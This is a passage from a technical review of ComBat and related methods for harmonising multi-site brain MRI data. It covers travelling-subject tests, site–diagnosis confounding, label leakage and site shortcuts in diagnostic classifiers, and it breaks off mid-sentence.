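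CovBat matters more for diagnostic models, because they combine features. Suppose that the thicknesses of two regions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, as they would after a perfect run of ComBat. The two thicknesses have a correlation of 0.8 at A and are uncorrelated at B. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 0.63 at A and 1.41 at B. A person with a large difference probably comes from B, although you couldn't tell this from either thickness alone. A linear classifier, such as Rahbar's site probe, which scored zero after ComBat, mostly relies on differences in means and could miss this pattern, but a more flexible classifier can learn it.

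To remove such patterns, CovBat first runs ComBat and sets the covariate effects aside. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the features vary together and gives each person a score on each. CovBat equalises the mean and spread of these scores across sites, converts them back into features and restores the covariate effects. Chen and colleagues tested it on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American study. After CovBat, machine-learning classifiers could no longer identify scans from Siemens machines, but they could still predict the diagnosis. The scanner was easier to identify after ordinary ComBat, which qualifies the encouraging result of 2018. But CovBat needs plenty of data. According to Bayer and colleagues, it can make the site easier to detect when there are fewer than about 25 people and 48 or more features.

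Longitudinal ComBat adds a term for each person, so that repeated scans of one brain aren't treated as independent. The model resembles the one that the Japanese team fitted to their nine travellers, and the review *Image harmonization* notes that researchers have also used it for travelling subjects. Users can estimate the model in two ways. In simulations that Bayer and colleagues describe, one way gave more statistical power but too many false positives, while the other controlled false positives but had less power. A more recent method, in *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations*, handles both repeated scans and nonlinear effects.

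Tensor-ComBat is for measurements at every voxel instead of whole regions. Ordinary ComBat ignores where voxels are, although neighbouring voxels tend to share the same distortion. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-informed image harmonization results in improved scanner effect removal and prediction*, built voxel positions into the model and tested it on 2,108 ADNI scans from 58 sites. Before harmonisation, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of voxels, and the spread differed at 52%. Ordinary ComBat and Tensor-ComBat both reduced the first figure to below 0.5% and the second to below 4%.

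Tensor-ComBat did better than ComBat on other measures. Age, sex, diagnosis and a genetic risk factor explained 75% of the variation in its output, against 63% after ComBat, and it produced fewer outliers. But Reinhardt and colleagues calculated those percentages with the same type of regression that Tensor-ComBat uses, which may favour the new method. When they compared the scanners' average images voxel by voxel, the typical difference was 7% smaller after Tensor-ComBat than after ComBat. This version of Tensor-ComBat treated the brain as a stack of separate slices. The version that handled the whole volume at once was not significantly better than ComBat in that comparison.

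Cortical thickness varies more among old people than among young ones, so a hospital with many old patients should have a wider spread of measurements. Ordinary ComBat treats the extra spread as a scanner effect and narrows it. *ComBatLS* describes a version that preserves the covariates' effects on spread as well as on the mean, and compares it with ComBat-GAM on scans of 52,098 healthy people. The two methods removed site differences about equally well. They moved the average person by less than half a percentile in the ranking of each feature, but for 47% of people they disagreed on whether at least one feature fell in the top or bottom 5%. The choice of method can therefore affect whether a scan looks abnormal.

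ComBat also needs a site label for every scan. If a site replaced a coil halfway through a study and nobody recorded the date, its data contain two scanner effects under one label, and ComBat removes only their average. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) describes ComBat-GMM, which allows a site's values to form several overlapping bell curves instead of one and can detect hidden groups of this kind. The same paper notes that ComBat and its variants rely on clean data from comparable populations at each site, which hospitals rarely have. Outliers and patients with visible disease distort the estimates of shift and scale.

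### Slopes, missing covariates and small sites

None of the variants in the table corrects for a scanner that changes the effect of a covariate. Jodoin and colleagues show how easily this happens. If a scanner multiplies every measurement by 1.1, it also multiplies the slope with age, so a loss of 0.004 mm a year becomes 0.0044 mm. ComBat still corrects everyone with the common slope. If the other sites fix that slope at 0.004 mm a year, the error reaches 0.012 mm for people 30 years from the average age. This is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, but it is in the same direction for all the older patients. The wrong slope also inflates the estimate of the site's spread, because the model counts part of the ageing effect as random variation.

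The analyst must specify every covariate whose effect should be preserved. If hospital A recruits more heavy drinkers, whose cortex really is thinner, and drinking isn't a covariate, ComBat treats the thinness as a site effect and removes it. Specifying the covariate helps only if the sites' ranges of it overlap. Bayer and colleagues give the example of a site that scans only young people, with a machine that underestimates cortical thickness. The site has no data from older people, so ComBat has to apply the age trend from other sites and may raise the young people's values too far. In simulations, ComBat-GAM harmonised sites better when their age ranges partly overlapped than when they didn't overlap at all.

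Bayer and colleagues advise at least 20 to 30 people per site. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) cites newer work in which 16 to 32 were enough when a large reference site was available. The endometriosis researchers analysed the raw features as well as the harmonised ones because they did not regard ComBat as a guaranteed correction. Advice about unequal sites is less clear. Bayer and colleagues warn against ComBat when sites differ greatly in size, because shrinkage then corrects them to different degrees, but they also conclude that a large total sample matters more than similar site sizes.

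Ordinary ComBat adjusts each hospital's data towards the average of all hospitals, which changes whenever a new one joins. Jodoin and colleagues recommend Pairwise-ComBat, which adjusts each hospital's data separately towards one fixed, well-populated reference dataset. It otherwise has the same strengths and weaknesses as ordinary ComBat. Hospitals that can't share individual records can use distributed ComBat, in which they exchange only summary statistics with a central site. It gives practically the same estimates as ordinary ComBat.

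### Tests with travelling subjects

Travelling subjects allow a direct test of ComBat, because it should remove differences between machines and keep real differences. Xiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Mitigating inter-scanner heterogeneity in brain MRI data* (January 2026), used two travellers, 28 scanners and 995 brain measurements. Every measurement varied between scanners, cortical volume and area least and functional connectivity most. ComBat corrected most of the measurements but had less success with connectivity. Xiao and colleagues then looked for associations between brain measurements and traits in 7,035 people. Pooling the uncorrected data produced an excess of significant but unreliable associations, and ComBat corrected this.

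A larger group of travellers gave more mixed results. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* (Richter, Winzeck and colleagues, 2022) used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers from Cambridge in England and Turku in Finland. Some volunteers had two scans on one scanner within six months, and others had two scans on different scanners. The variation in the first group is random noise, so any extra variation in the second group comes from the change of scanner.

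For diffusion measurements, changing scanners added significant variation in most of the brain areas tested. Ordinary ComBat, ComBat-GAM and longitudinal ComBat removed all of it except in the white matter of the upper brain, where a small to moderate effect remained. To test whether the methods preserved real ageing effects, other volunteers were scanned again after several years, on both their original scanner and a different one. In the uncorrected diffusion data, the yearly change measured across two scanners agreed poorly with the change measured on a single scanner. All three methods restored the agreement.

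In structural scans, changing scanner added no significant variation to volumes or cortical thickness, and harmonisation slightly obscured the real changes over time. This was most noticeable for the thickness of the whole cortex and for the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. In the volunteers who returned after years, ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM increased the scanner-related variation in ventricle volume by three percentage points. Richter and colleagues suggest that scanners may affect fluid and tissue differently. If so, shrinkage could introduce an error, because it pulls the estimated scanner effect for the ventricles towards the estimates for tissue, and the study had only seven areas from which to estimate a typical effect.

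All the machines were 3-tesla Siemens models with the same settings for structural scans, and the sample was too small to rule out minor scanner effects. But similar equipment is not always enough, as Shou and colleagues found differences among machines from one manufacturer. Without travellers, researchers can't easily tell whether scanner effects are present, and applying ComBat just in case may remove some real signal.

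Richter and colleagues also randomly split people into two groups 1,000 times and counted how often the groups differed significantly. The false positive rate stayed near the expected 5% for every method. In comparisons of group averages, ordinary ComBat and ComBat-GAM produced somewhat more false positives than uncorrected data for every measure except volume, but none of the rates was significantly above 5%.

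### Tests on groups of patients

The main evidence on comparing patients with controls comes from ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans. Radua, Vieta and colleagues (2020), in *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences*, compared three approaches using data from 33 sites on 2,897 people with schizophrenia and 3,141 controls. The first, a meta-analysis, compares patients with controls within each site and then averages the results. The second, a mixed-effects analysis, pools the individuals and gives each site its own shift, but assumes the same spread at every site. The third runs ComBat, with diagnosis, age and sex as covariates, and then fits an ordinary regression.

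All three approaches gave similar estimates of the group differences, and ComBat's were the most statistically significant. To measure statistical power, Radua and colleagues chose the brain regions where all three approaches found a very clear difference, and assumed those differences were real. They then drew ten sites at random, 500 times, and counted how often each approach found the differences again.

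| Approach | Power with ten sites | Chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 53.7% | 2.4% |
| Mixed-effects analysis | 80.4% | 2.7% |
| ComBat | 83.5% | 2.5% |

Most of the gain came from pooling individuals, which the mixed-effects analysis also does. ComBat added three percentage points, and it helped most in regions where differences between sites made up a large share of the total variation. The false-positive rates come from shuffling diagnoses within each site, which keeps each site's number of patients the same. Patients and controls were distributed similarly across these sites, so the rates are weak evidence about studies in which most of the patients come from a few hospitals.

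Bayer and colleagues recommend harmonising thicknesses and volumes separately, since they have different units and ranges. Radua and colleagues found that power was 83.5% whether they harmonised them separately or together. They also split the software into one function that estimates the correction and another that applies it, because the earlier version did both at once and could not correct a test set using only the training set.

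ComBat adjusts the table of measured features, whereas HACA3, a neural network, alters the image before the features are measured. *Evaluation of neuroCombat and deep learning harmonization for multi-site magnetic resonance neuroimaging* (Scholten, McMaster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in young people aged 7 to 21, about half of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. The 164 scans came from one scanner in Edmonton and one in Calgary. The Calgary scanner was upgraded during the study, so the researchers treated its scans from before and after the upgrade as coming from two sites. They measured ten brain regions that earlier studies had found to be smaller after prenatal alcohol exposure.

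| Harmonisation | Regions with a significant site effect | Change in estimated effect of alcohol, right superior frontal gyrus | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | reference | 0.034 |
| ComBat | 0 | 5% smaller | 0.035 |
| HACA3 | 7 | 8% smaller | 0.17 |
| HACA3, then ComBat | 0 | 14% smaller | 0.20 |

HACA3 made the images look more alike, but site effects remained in the same seven regions. ComBat removed them all and kept the one regional effect of alcohol that was significant in the raw data. The comparison somewhat favours ComBat, because the test for site effects compares average volumes between sites after allowing for covariates, and ComBat adjusts precisely those averages. HACA3 was also at a disadvantage because Scholten and colleagues used a version trained only on adults.

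## What does ComBat do when diagnosis and hospital go together?

If one hospital has most of the patients, the illness produces a difference between hospitals that ComBat can treat as a scanner difference, even when the scanners agree perfectly. If the analyst doesn't include diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat removes part of the illness's effect. Including it protects that effect but makes later results look more certain than they are. ComBat may then also need a new patient's diagnosis before it can correct the scan being used to diagnose them.

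### Leaving the diagnosis out

Suppose again that hospital A has 90 patients and 10 controls, and hospital B has 10 patients and 90 controls. Suppose also that the illness enlarges one of the brain's ventricles by 0.5 standard deviations and that the two scanners measure identically. If the average control is at 0, the average patient is at 0.5. The overall average is then 0.45 at A and 0.05 at B, so the hospitals differ by 0.40 only because A scanned a larger share of patients.

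The simplest correction, centring, subtracts each hospital's average from the measurements of everyone there. ComBat's shift does the same if diagnosis is not a covariate, apart from some shrinkage.

| Average value | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 90 patients at A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 controls at A | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| 10 patients at B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90 controls at B | 0.00 | −0.05 |
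| All patients | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| All controls | 0.00 | −0.09 |

The average difference between all patients and all controls falls from 0.50 to 0.18. Within each hospital it is still 0.50, because subtracting the same number from two people's values doesn't change the difference between them. The pooled difference shrinks because 81% of patient–control pairs are a patient from A and a control from B, and after centring these differ by only 0.10 on average. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the feature's AUC drops from 0.64 to 0.55 in the pooled data and stays at 0.64 within each hospital.

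If two hospitals are the same size and patients make up a share *p* of the people at one and 1 − *p* at the other, centring each hospital's data leaves 4*p*(1 − *p*) of the true difference between patients and controls. All of the difference remains at *p* = 0.5, but only 36% remains at *p* = 0.9.

A model's score can therefore fall after harmonisation because the correction removed a shortcut or because it removed signs of the illness, and the two cannot be distinguished from the fall alone. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, published in 2023, describes an attempt to detect cancer from RNA in blood platelets. The researchers could not correct a clear hospital effect without making their classifiers worse. When they tested two classifiers on 37 new patients and 36 controls from a single centre, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, so much of the earlier accuracy had probably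 come from differences between hospitals. Without the new samples, the researchers could have concluded that the correction made the classifiers worse by removing signs of cancer.

Centring can also fail to hide the hospital. Suppose a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, with an average of 0.30 at A and 0.45 at B. After centring, the values are −0.30 and 0.70 at A, and −0.45 and 0.55 at B. Each of these four values occurs at only one hospital, so a decision tree, which splits people by cut-offs, can identify the hospital exactly from this feature.

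Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, found this effect in real data. As an extreme test, they treated the target as the nuisance variable and removed it from each feature by linear regression, which for two groups means subtracting each group's mean. This raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 on two yes-or-no heart measurements. In bank data, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.98 even though they had first shuffled the features to remove any information about the target. Removing weaker nuisance variables raised the score in five of ten datasets. The problem arose with nonlinear models, and mainly with features that were coarse or far from a bell curve, so it is less of a concern for cortical thickness than for yes-or-no clinical data.

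### Why overlap is necessary

Now suppose that A has only patients and B only controls. The one thing the pooled data show is the gap between the two groups, which is

gap = illness effect + (shift at A − shift at B)

A gap of 0.5 could come from an illness effect of 0.5 and identical scanners. It could equally come from no illness effect and a scanner at A that reads 0.5 too high, or from an illness effect of 1.0 and a scanner at A that reads 0.5 too low. As with scanner and recruitment differences, collecting more scans can't show which explanation is right. Statisticians say the illness effect is not identifiable. Centring sets both hospitals' averages to zero, which removes any illness effect along with the scanner difference. Adding diagnosis as a covariate doesn't help, because the columns for diagnosis and hospital are identical and the regression has no unique solution.

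If A also has controls, we can separate the illness effect from the shift between hospitals. Comparing patients with controls at A gives the illness effect, and comparing controls at A with controls at B gives the shift. This assumes that the illness has the same effect at both hospitals and that the two groups of controls are alike.

*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* calls the task "fundamentally ill-posed" when site and biology are correlated. The problem also affects newer methods. Some neural networks learn to produce images from which the site can't be identified. If site and illness go together, such a network may have to erase signs of the illness to hide the site.

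### Putting the diagnosis in

Including diagnosis as a covariate keeps ComBat from removing the illness signal, as long as the hospitals overlap somewhat in diagnosis. ComBat then estimates the illness effect and the hospital shifts together, and subtracts only the shifts. In the example, it would recover the full difference of 0.5 on average. But the estimate depends heavily on the 10 controls at A and the 10 patients at B, and the adjusted data no longer show that dependence.

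Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain what goes wrong, using gene measurements with batches in place of hospitals. Any estimate of a shift contains some error, and subtracting the estimate passes that error on to everyone in the batch. For hospitals A and B, the standard error of the estimated gap between the scanners is 0.24 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, everyone at A ends up 0.24 too high relative to B. Hospital A has 90% of the patients but only 10% of the controls, so the error adds 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19 to the difference between the groups. In another sample the error could go the other way, so the estimated difference is right on average, but it is much less certain than an ordinary test assumes.

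Nygaard and colleagues measure the problem with an effective sample size. For each hospital, they calculate

ν = 1 / (1/patients + 1/controls)

and add up the results. A and B each contribute 1/(1/90 + 1/10) = 9, which makes 18. A test that ignores the hospitals uses 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. The true standard error is therefore √(50/18), or 1.67, times the one the test reports. The 200 people provide only as much information about the illness as 72 people would if each hospital had equal numbers of patients and controls.

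The table shows both calculations for two hospitals with 100 people each. The false-positive rates are for a test at the usual 5% level, after a correction without ComBat's shrinkage. Shrinkage would lower these rates somewhat.

| Patients at A and at B | Difference left if diagnosis is ignored (true value 0.50) | Effective number of people | False positives if diagnosis is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
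| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 200 | 5% |
| 70 and 30 | 0.42 | 168 | 7% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.18 | 72 | 24% |
| 99 and 1 | 0.02 | 8 | 70% |
| 100 and 0 | 0.00 | 0 | no estimate possible |

A moderate imbalance does little harm either way. Scanning more people in the same proportions can't offset a severe imbalance, because the ratio of effective to actual sample size depends only on those proportions. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random numbers in place of gene data, finding about the same excess of small *p*-values with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

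They also reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. When they used ComBat with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes differed significantly between the drugs. When they instead left the data unadjusted and included batch in the final statistical model, 11 did.

Johnson, one of ComBat's inventors, co-authored a paper that later confirmed the problem, *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In its simulations of a very unbalanced cancer study, ComBat gave a false-positive rate of 18.3% at a nominal 5%, compared with 6.8% in a balanced version. A further step that allowed for the shared errors reduced the rate in the unbalanced study to 4.8%. When the batches also differed greatly in spread, ComBat's false-positive rate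 fell below 5%, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. *Simulating ComBat*, which used a different kind of genetic data, extends the warning to balanced samples.

For unbalanced data, Nygaard and colleagues recommend keeping the batch, here the hospital, in the final statistical model. This works for comparing groups but not for a diagnostic model, which could use the hospital as a shortcut if given it as an input.

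In a diagnostic model, the leftover error becomes another shortcut. Because it is the same for everyone at a hospital, a mixed-site split doesn't expose it. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated this with gene data from two batches, using ComBat with the class as a covariate whenever the two overlapped. They estimated accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data as the test set. When the classes did not differ, the estimate was roughly correct only if batch and class were unrelated, and ComBat could not fix it otherwise. When the classes did differ and were only mildly imbalanced across batches, cross-validation gave a usable estimate and ComBat improved the classifier.

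### The label that a clinic doesn't have

Preserving the diagnosis raises another difficulty when the model meets a new patient. On one line, as in *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping*, ComBat's correction is

adjusted value = (*y* − α − *x*β − γ) / δ + α + *x*β

The covariates *x* appear in the formula twice, before and after the division by the site's scale δ. If diagnosis is one of them, applying the formula to a new person requires knowing whether that person is ill. Supplying the true diagnosis is target leakage.

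The formula also gives the size of the leak. If the illness effect is *b*, changing a person's label from control to patient changes the adjusted value by *b*(1 − 1/δ), which is 0.08 when *b* = 0.5 and δ = 1.2. At a hospital with an above-average spread (δ > 1), using the true label moves patients closer to the typical patient and controls closer to the typical control, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. At a hospital with a below-average spread, it does the opposite. If δ = 1, the label cancels out. A version of ComBat that corrects only the averages sets δ to 1, so it could preserve the diagnosis in the training data and still adjust a new scan from the same hospitals without a label, although the errors that Nygaard and colleagues describe would remain.

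Researchers still give ComBat the diagnosis in prediction studies. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), an autism study, did so for 1,035 people from 20 groups of sites. The paper describes the resulting scores as exploratory because the researchers could not confirm that every step had used only the training data.

### An experiment with balanced and unbalanced sites

In *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the dilemma by comparing five schemes. The schemes that harmonised the data all used ComBat-GAM.

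| Scheme | How the researchers treated the data |
|---|---|
| Unharmonised | Pooled the data without correction |
| Target-blind | Estimated the correction from the training set, without the target |
| Leaked labels | Estimated it from the training set with the target as a covariate, then used the true targets of the test set to apply it |
| All data first | As above, but estimated it from all the data before the split |
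| PrettYharmonize | Their own method, which tries out every possible label |

They applied each scheme to four tasks, and for each task they drew one unbalanced and one balanced sample from existing collections.

The first task was predicting age from grey-matter volumes. The unbalanced sample had 118 people from each of four datasets with non-overlapping age ranges (19–26, 27–40, 41–60 and 61–79). The balanced sample had 788 people from three datasets, each covering ages 19 to 77. For predicting sex, the unbalanced sample had 295 people from each of two datasets, one 5% female and the other 95% female. The balanced sample was the same as for age.

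The third task was to distinguish people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from controls, using cortical thickness and related measures from ADNI. The unbalanced sample had 100 patients and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another, almost exactly as in hospitals A and B. The balanced sample had 126 patients and 126 controls from one site, and 56 of each from another.

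In the fourth, the task was to predict from eight blood measurements, such as pH and lactate, whether intensive-care patients with sepsis would leave hospital alive. In the unbalanced sample, all but one patient survived at each of ten sites, and all but one died at each of the other ten. In the balanced sample, half the patients at each of the 20 sites died.

Nieto and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, with every site in both the training and test sets. The first column of results below was calculated for this report from their sample sizes. It gives the score of a rule that uses only the site to make predictions. For age, the prediction is the midpoint of each site's age range, and the calculation assumes that ages are evenly spread within that range.

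| Task | Site alone | Unharmonised | Target-blind | Leaked labels | All data first | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, unbalanced (average error, years) | 3.6 | 6.2 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Age, balanced (average error, years) | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Sex, unbalanced (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sex, balanced (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
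| Dementia, unbalanced (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dementia, balanced (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis deaths, unbalanced (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis deaths, balanced (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Target-blind ComBat did badly in every unbalanced sample. For age prediction, where the sites' age ranges did not overlap, it removed the signal completely, and the model predicted the average age for everyone. In the balanced samples it did no harm, but none of the schemes clearly improved on the raw data. For dementia, all five scored within 0.003 of one another.

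The unharmonised models scored higher for sex, dementia and sepsis when the sites were unbalanced, which Nieto and colleagues attribute to the site shortcut. The comparison is imperfect because the two samples for each task contain different people. But for dementia the balanced sample was larger (364 people against 220), which would normally help a model.

Target-blind ComBat lowers the AUC on the unbalanced dementia data from 0.81 to 0.64. The balanced sample suggests that the disease signal alone gives an AUC of about 0.71, so ComBat seems to have removed some of that signal along with the site shortcut. The AUC of 0.64 doesn't show how much of each was removed, and someone using ComBat as a check might conclude too readily that the model had mostly recognised the site.

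Nieto and colleagues attribute the gains of the two schemes that used test labels to label leakage. But the same schemes also used the test labels in the balanced samples, where site did not predict the target, and their scores there hardly changed or fell slightly. This suggests that site contributed to the gains.

### Pretending to know the diagnosis

PrettYharmonize avoids the need for a test label by trying every possible one. For a diagnosis it works as follows.

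1. Split the training set into an inner training part and a validation part. Fit ComBat to the inner part with the true diagnosis as a covariate, and train a classifier on the harmonised data.
2. Harmonise each person in the validation part twice, once as if they were a patient and once as if they were a control. The classifier scores both versions.
3. Repeat with other splits until everyone in the training set has a pair of scores. Train a second classifier to predict the true diagnosis from the pair.
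4. Refit ComBat and the first classifier on the whole training set. For a new person, harmonise the scan both ways and give the two scores to the second classifier.

When the label is age, the method tries evenly spaced values. The right label should preserve the signs of illness and a wrong one should distort them, so the second classifier can learn to tell right labels from wrong ones. PrettYharmonize never uses the true test labels, unlike the two leaking schemes, yet it matched those schemes for dementia and beat them for sepsis.

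But the method has to know which site each scan came from, and the formula for ComBat's correction suggests that it can pass this on to the second classifier. Changing the pretended label changes a feature by *b*(1 − 1/δ), which contains the site's scale but nothing from the person's own scan. Nieto and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier, for dementia and sepsis. It multiplies each feature by a weight *w* and adds up the results, so on its internal scale, the log-odds, the two scores differ by

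score as patient − score as control = sum over features of *w* × *b* × (1 − 1/δ)

This number is the same for everyone at a site and usually differs between sites. The pair of scores can therefore identify the site, and in the unbalanced ADNI sample, knowing the site is enough to diagnose 91% of people correctly. For sepsis, if blood measurements vary more among dying patients than among survivors, sites where most patients died would have larger scales, and the difference between the scores would help predict the outcome. That could explain why PrettYharmonize gained most on the sepsis data.

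The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. PrettYharmonize improved on the raw data only when sites were unbalanced, and there the site-only rule beat it for age, dementia and sepsis. The simulated MAREoS benchmark provides evidence against the explanation. In data with a site signal but no real one, PrettYharmonize cut balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%. Testing on held-out sites, or comparing patients with controls only within each site, would settle whether the explanation is right. Nieto and colleagues did neither, though they say further research should separate the benefit of combining two classifiers from that of harmonisation. Until one of these tests is done, an AUC of 0.84 on sites this unbalanced is not evidence that a model recognises dementia.

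### Comparing only comparable people

Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, treat the site effect as a causal question, asking how a person's measurements would change if another site had scanned them. Pooled data can show this only under certain conditions. One is overlap, or positivity, which means that people of every kind in the data must have had some chance of being scanned at each site. Another is ignorability, which means that no unrecorded trait influences both where people are scanned and what the scan shows. Travelling-subject studies largely meet both conditions because they scan the same people at several sites.

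ComBat produces a result even when these conditions fail, by extending age trends to ages that a site never scanned. In simulations with a known site effect, ComBat worked at any degree of overlap as long as the covariate's effect was linear. When the effect was curved, ComBat and ComBat-GAM both misestimated the site effect unless the overlap was nearly perfect. With very little overlap, the correction could leave the sites as different as before, or more so. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025) point out in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* that regression hides such failures, whereas matching exposes them because some people have no match.

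Bridgeford and colleagues' remedy, Matching cComBat, first drops people whose recorded traits make them very unlikely to appear at one of the sites. It then matches each person in a reference dataset with similar people in the other datasets, discards everyone without a match, and fits ComBat to the rest. If fewer than 30 people remain, the software stops with an error. Researchers can apply the correction to other people with similar traits, but applying it to anyone else requires a further assumption. In the simulations, the method performed nearly as well as a correction that used the true site effect.

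They then examined 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people, matching on age, sex and continent. Of the 351 pairs of datasets, 242 had too few comparable people to estimate a site effect. They found a significant site effect in about two-thirds of the remaining pairs. A conventional test that adjusted for the same three variables almost never found a site effect in pairs with little or no overlap. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that the sites agree.

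Bridgeford and colleagues matched people on demographic traits, but the same can be done with diagnosis. At hospitals A and B, one-to-one matching keeps 10 patients and 10 controls from each, or 40 of the 200 people. The estimated gap between the scanners then has a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.24 when everyone is included. Although the estimate is less precise, matching protects it against wrong assumptions about age and other covariates. For a site with no controls, such as Leuven in ABIDE II, matching would give no estimate of the site effect that covers both groups.

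Another option is to estimate the correction from healthy people alone. This avoids treating the effect of illness as a scanner effect, and a new scan can be adjusted without a diagnosis. At A and B, the estimate would rely on 10 controls at one hospital and 90 at the other, with a standard error of 0.33. *Robust-ComBat* similarly filters out people with disease before estimating the site's effect. It tests several filters on 240 simulated sites of 100 people each, where between 3% and 80% were ill. Where 80% are ill, even a perfect filter leaves only 20 people.

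All these approaches depend on what the sites recorded. The review by Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues examined 11,757 children from 21 American sites in a study that had tried to standardise its methods. Except for sex, every recorded trait differed significantly between sites, including parents' income and education. Clinical sites can also differ in how ill their patients are. If A is a specialist clinic and B a general hospital, A's patients may be much sicker than B's, and the effect of that difference would still be mistaken for a scanner effect after matching on age, sex and diagnosis.

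## What happens to diagnostic accuracy when whole hospitals are held out or the data are harmonised?

In a study of depression that pooled scans from 30 cohorts, accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers tested the models on sites held out of training. It fell just as far when they mixed sites across the training and test sets but harmonised the data with ComBat. This suggests that the models had mostly learned to recognise sites. The ComBat result alone can't establish this, because ComBat also removes signs of illness when the share of patients differs between sites. Other results from the same study help to settle the question.

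### Depression in 30 cohorts

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) used structural scans of 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 controls from the ENIGMA consortium. Each cohort counts as a site here. FreeSurfer measured the thickness and area of 68 cortical regions and the volumes of 16 deeper brain structures, giving 152 features per person. Earlier studies had reported accuracies from 53% to 91%, often with small samples.

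The researchers trained eight standard classifiers using ten-fold cross-validation, once with a mixed-site split, in which all ten folds had similar ages and sex ratios, and once with a held-out-site split.

| Balanced accuracy, range over eight classifiers | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-site split | 0.609–0.639 | 0.507–0.529 |
| Held-out-site split | 0.502–0.527 | 0.506–0.520 |

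The accuracy of the best classifier in the mixed-site split fell from 0.639 to 0.525 with ComBat, which Belov and colleagues had expected to improve the scores. At held-out sites, the same classifier scored 0.513 without ComBat and 0.515 with it. ComBat-GAM and CovBat did not improve accuracy there either.

In the mixed-site split, they estimated ComBat's correction from the training set and applied it to the test set. ComBat preserved the effects of age, sex and head size but not of diagnosis, so no diagnostic labels leaked into the correction. The training set provides no estimate for a held-out site, which therefore needs another procedure. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same consortium, describes one and refers to the 2024 study for the details. ComBat first harmonises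 the training sites with one another, then adjusts the test sites to the harmonised training data, which stay fixed. This requires scans from the test sites but not diagnoses.

Four cohorts (Pharmo, Cardiff, MODECT and San Raffaele) contained only patients, so ComBat would remove any sign of illness that all the patients in them shared. But these cohorts supplied only 178 patients, or 8% of the total, so they can't explain why accuracy was near chance overall.

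### What a model could score from site alone

The proportion of patients varied widely even among the other cohorts. Two cohorts from SHIP, a German population study, made up a third of all participants, and about a quarter of the people in them were patients, compared with 70% in the Dutch cohort NESDA.

The published cohort sizes can be used to calculate how well a model could do by knowing only each participant's site. A rule that calls everyone at a site depressed if the site's share of patients is above the overall 43%, and calls everyone else healthy, correctly classifies 66% of the patients and 68% of the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. That is higher than any of the eight classifiers achieved from the scans. Without the four patient-only cohorts, a rule of this kind still reaches 0.66, so excluding one-class sites would not have solved the problem.

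The pooled AUC also depends mainly on comparisons between people at different sites. Only 8% of the patient–control pairs used to calculate it come from the same cohort. In the other 92%, a difference between scanners can determine which person gets the higher score.

### A shortcut removed, or a signal lost?

Belov and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy after ComBat to the removal of site effects, but they can't rule out that ComBat also removed weak signs of depression. The second explanation fits their finding that, after ComBat, none of the volumes of deeper brain structures still helped a linear classifier, although earlier group comparisons had found a smaller hippocampus in people with depression.

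The strongest evidence for a shortcut comes from an analysis that did not need ComBat. The researchers equalised the numbers of patients and controls within every site, dropped the sites without controls, and repeated the mixed-site split. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. Equalising the numbers makes site useless for predicting diagnosis but leaves the scans unchanged, so any real sign of depression would still have been present. The smaller sample may account for some of the fall, although up to 3,438 of the 5,365 would have remained if the researchers equalised by discarding participants.

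The cohort sizes also limit how much signal ComBat could have removed. Centring left 36% of the true difference between patients and controls at hospitals A and B, and for any number of sites the share that remains is

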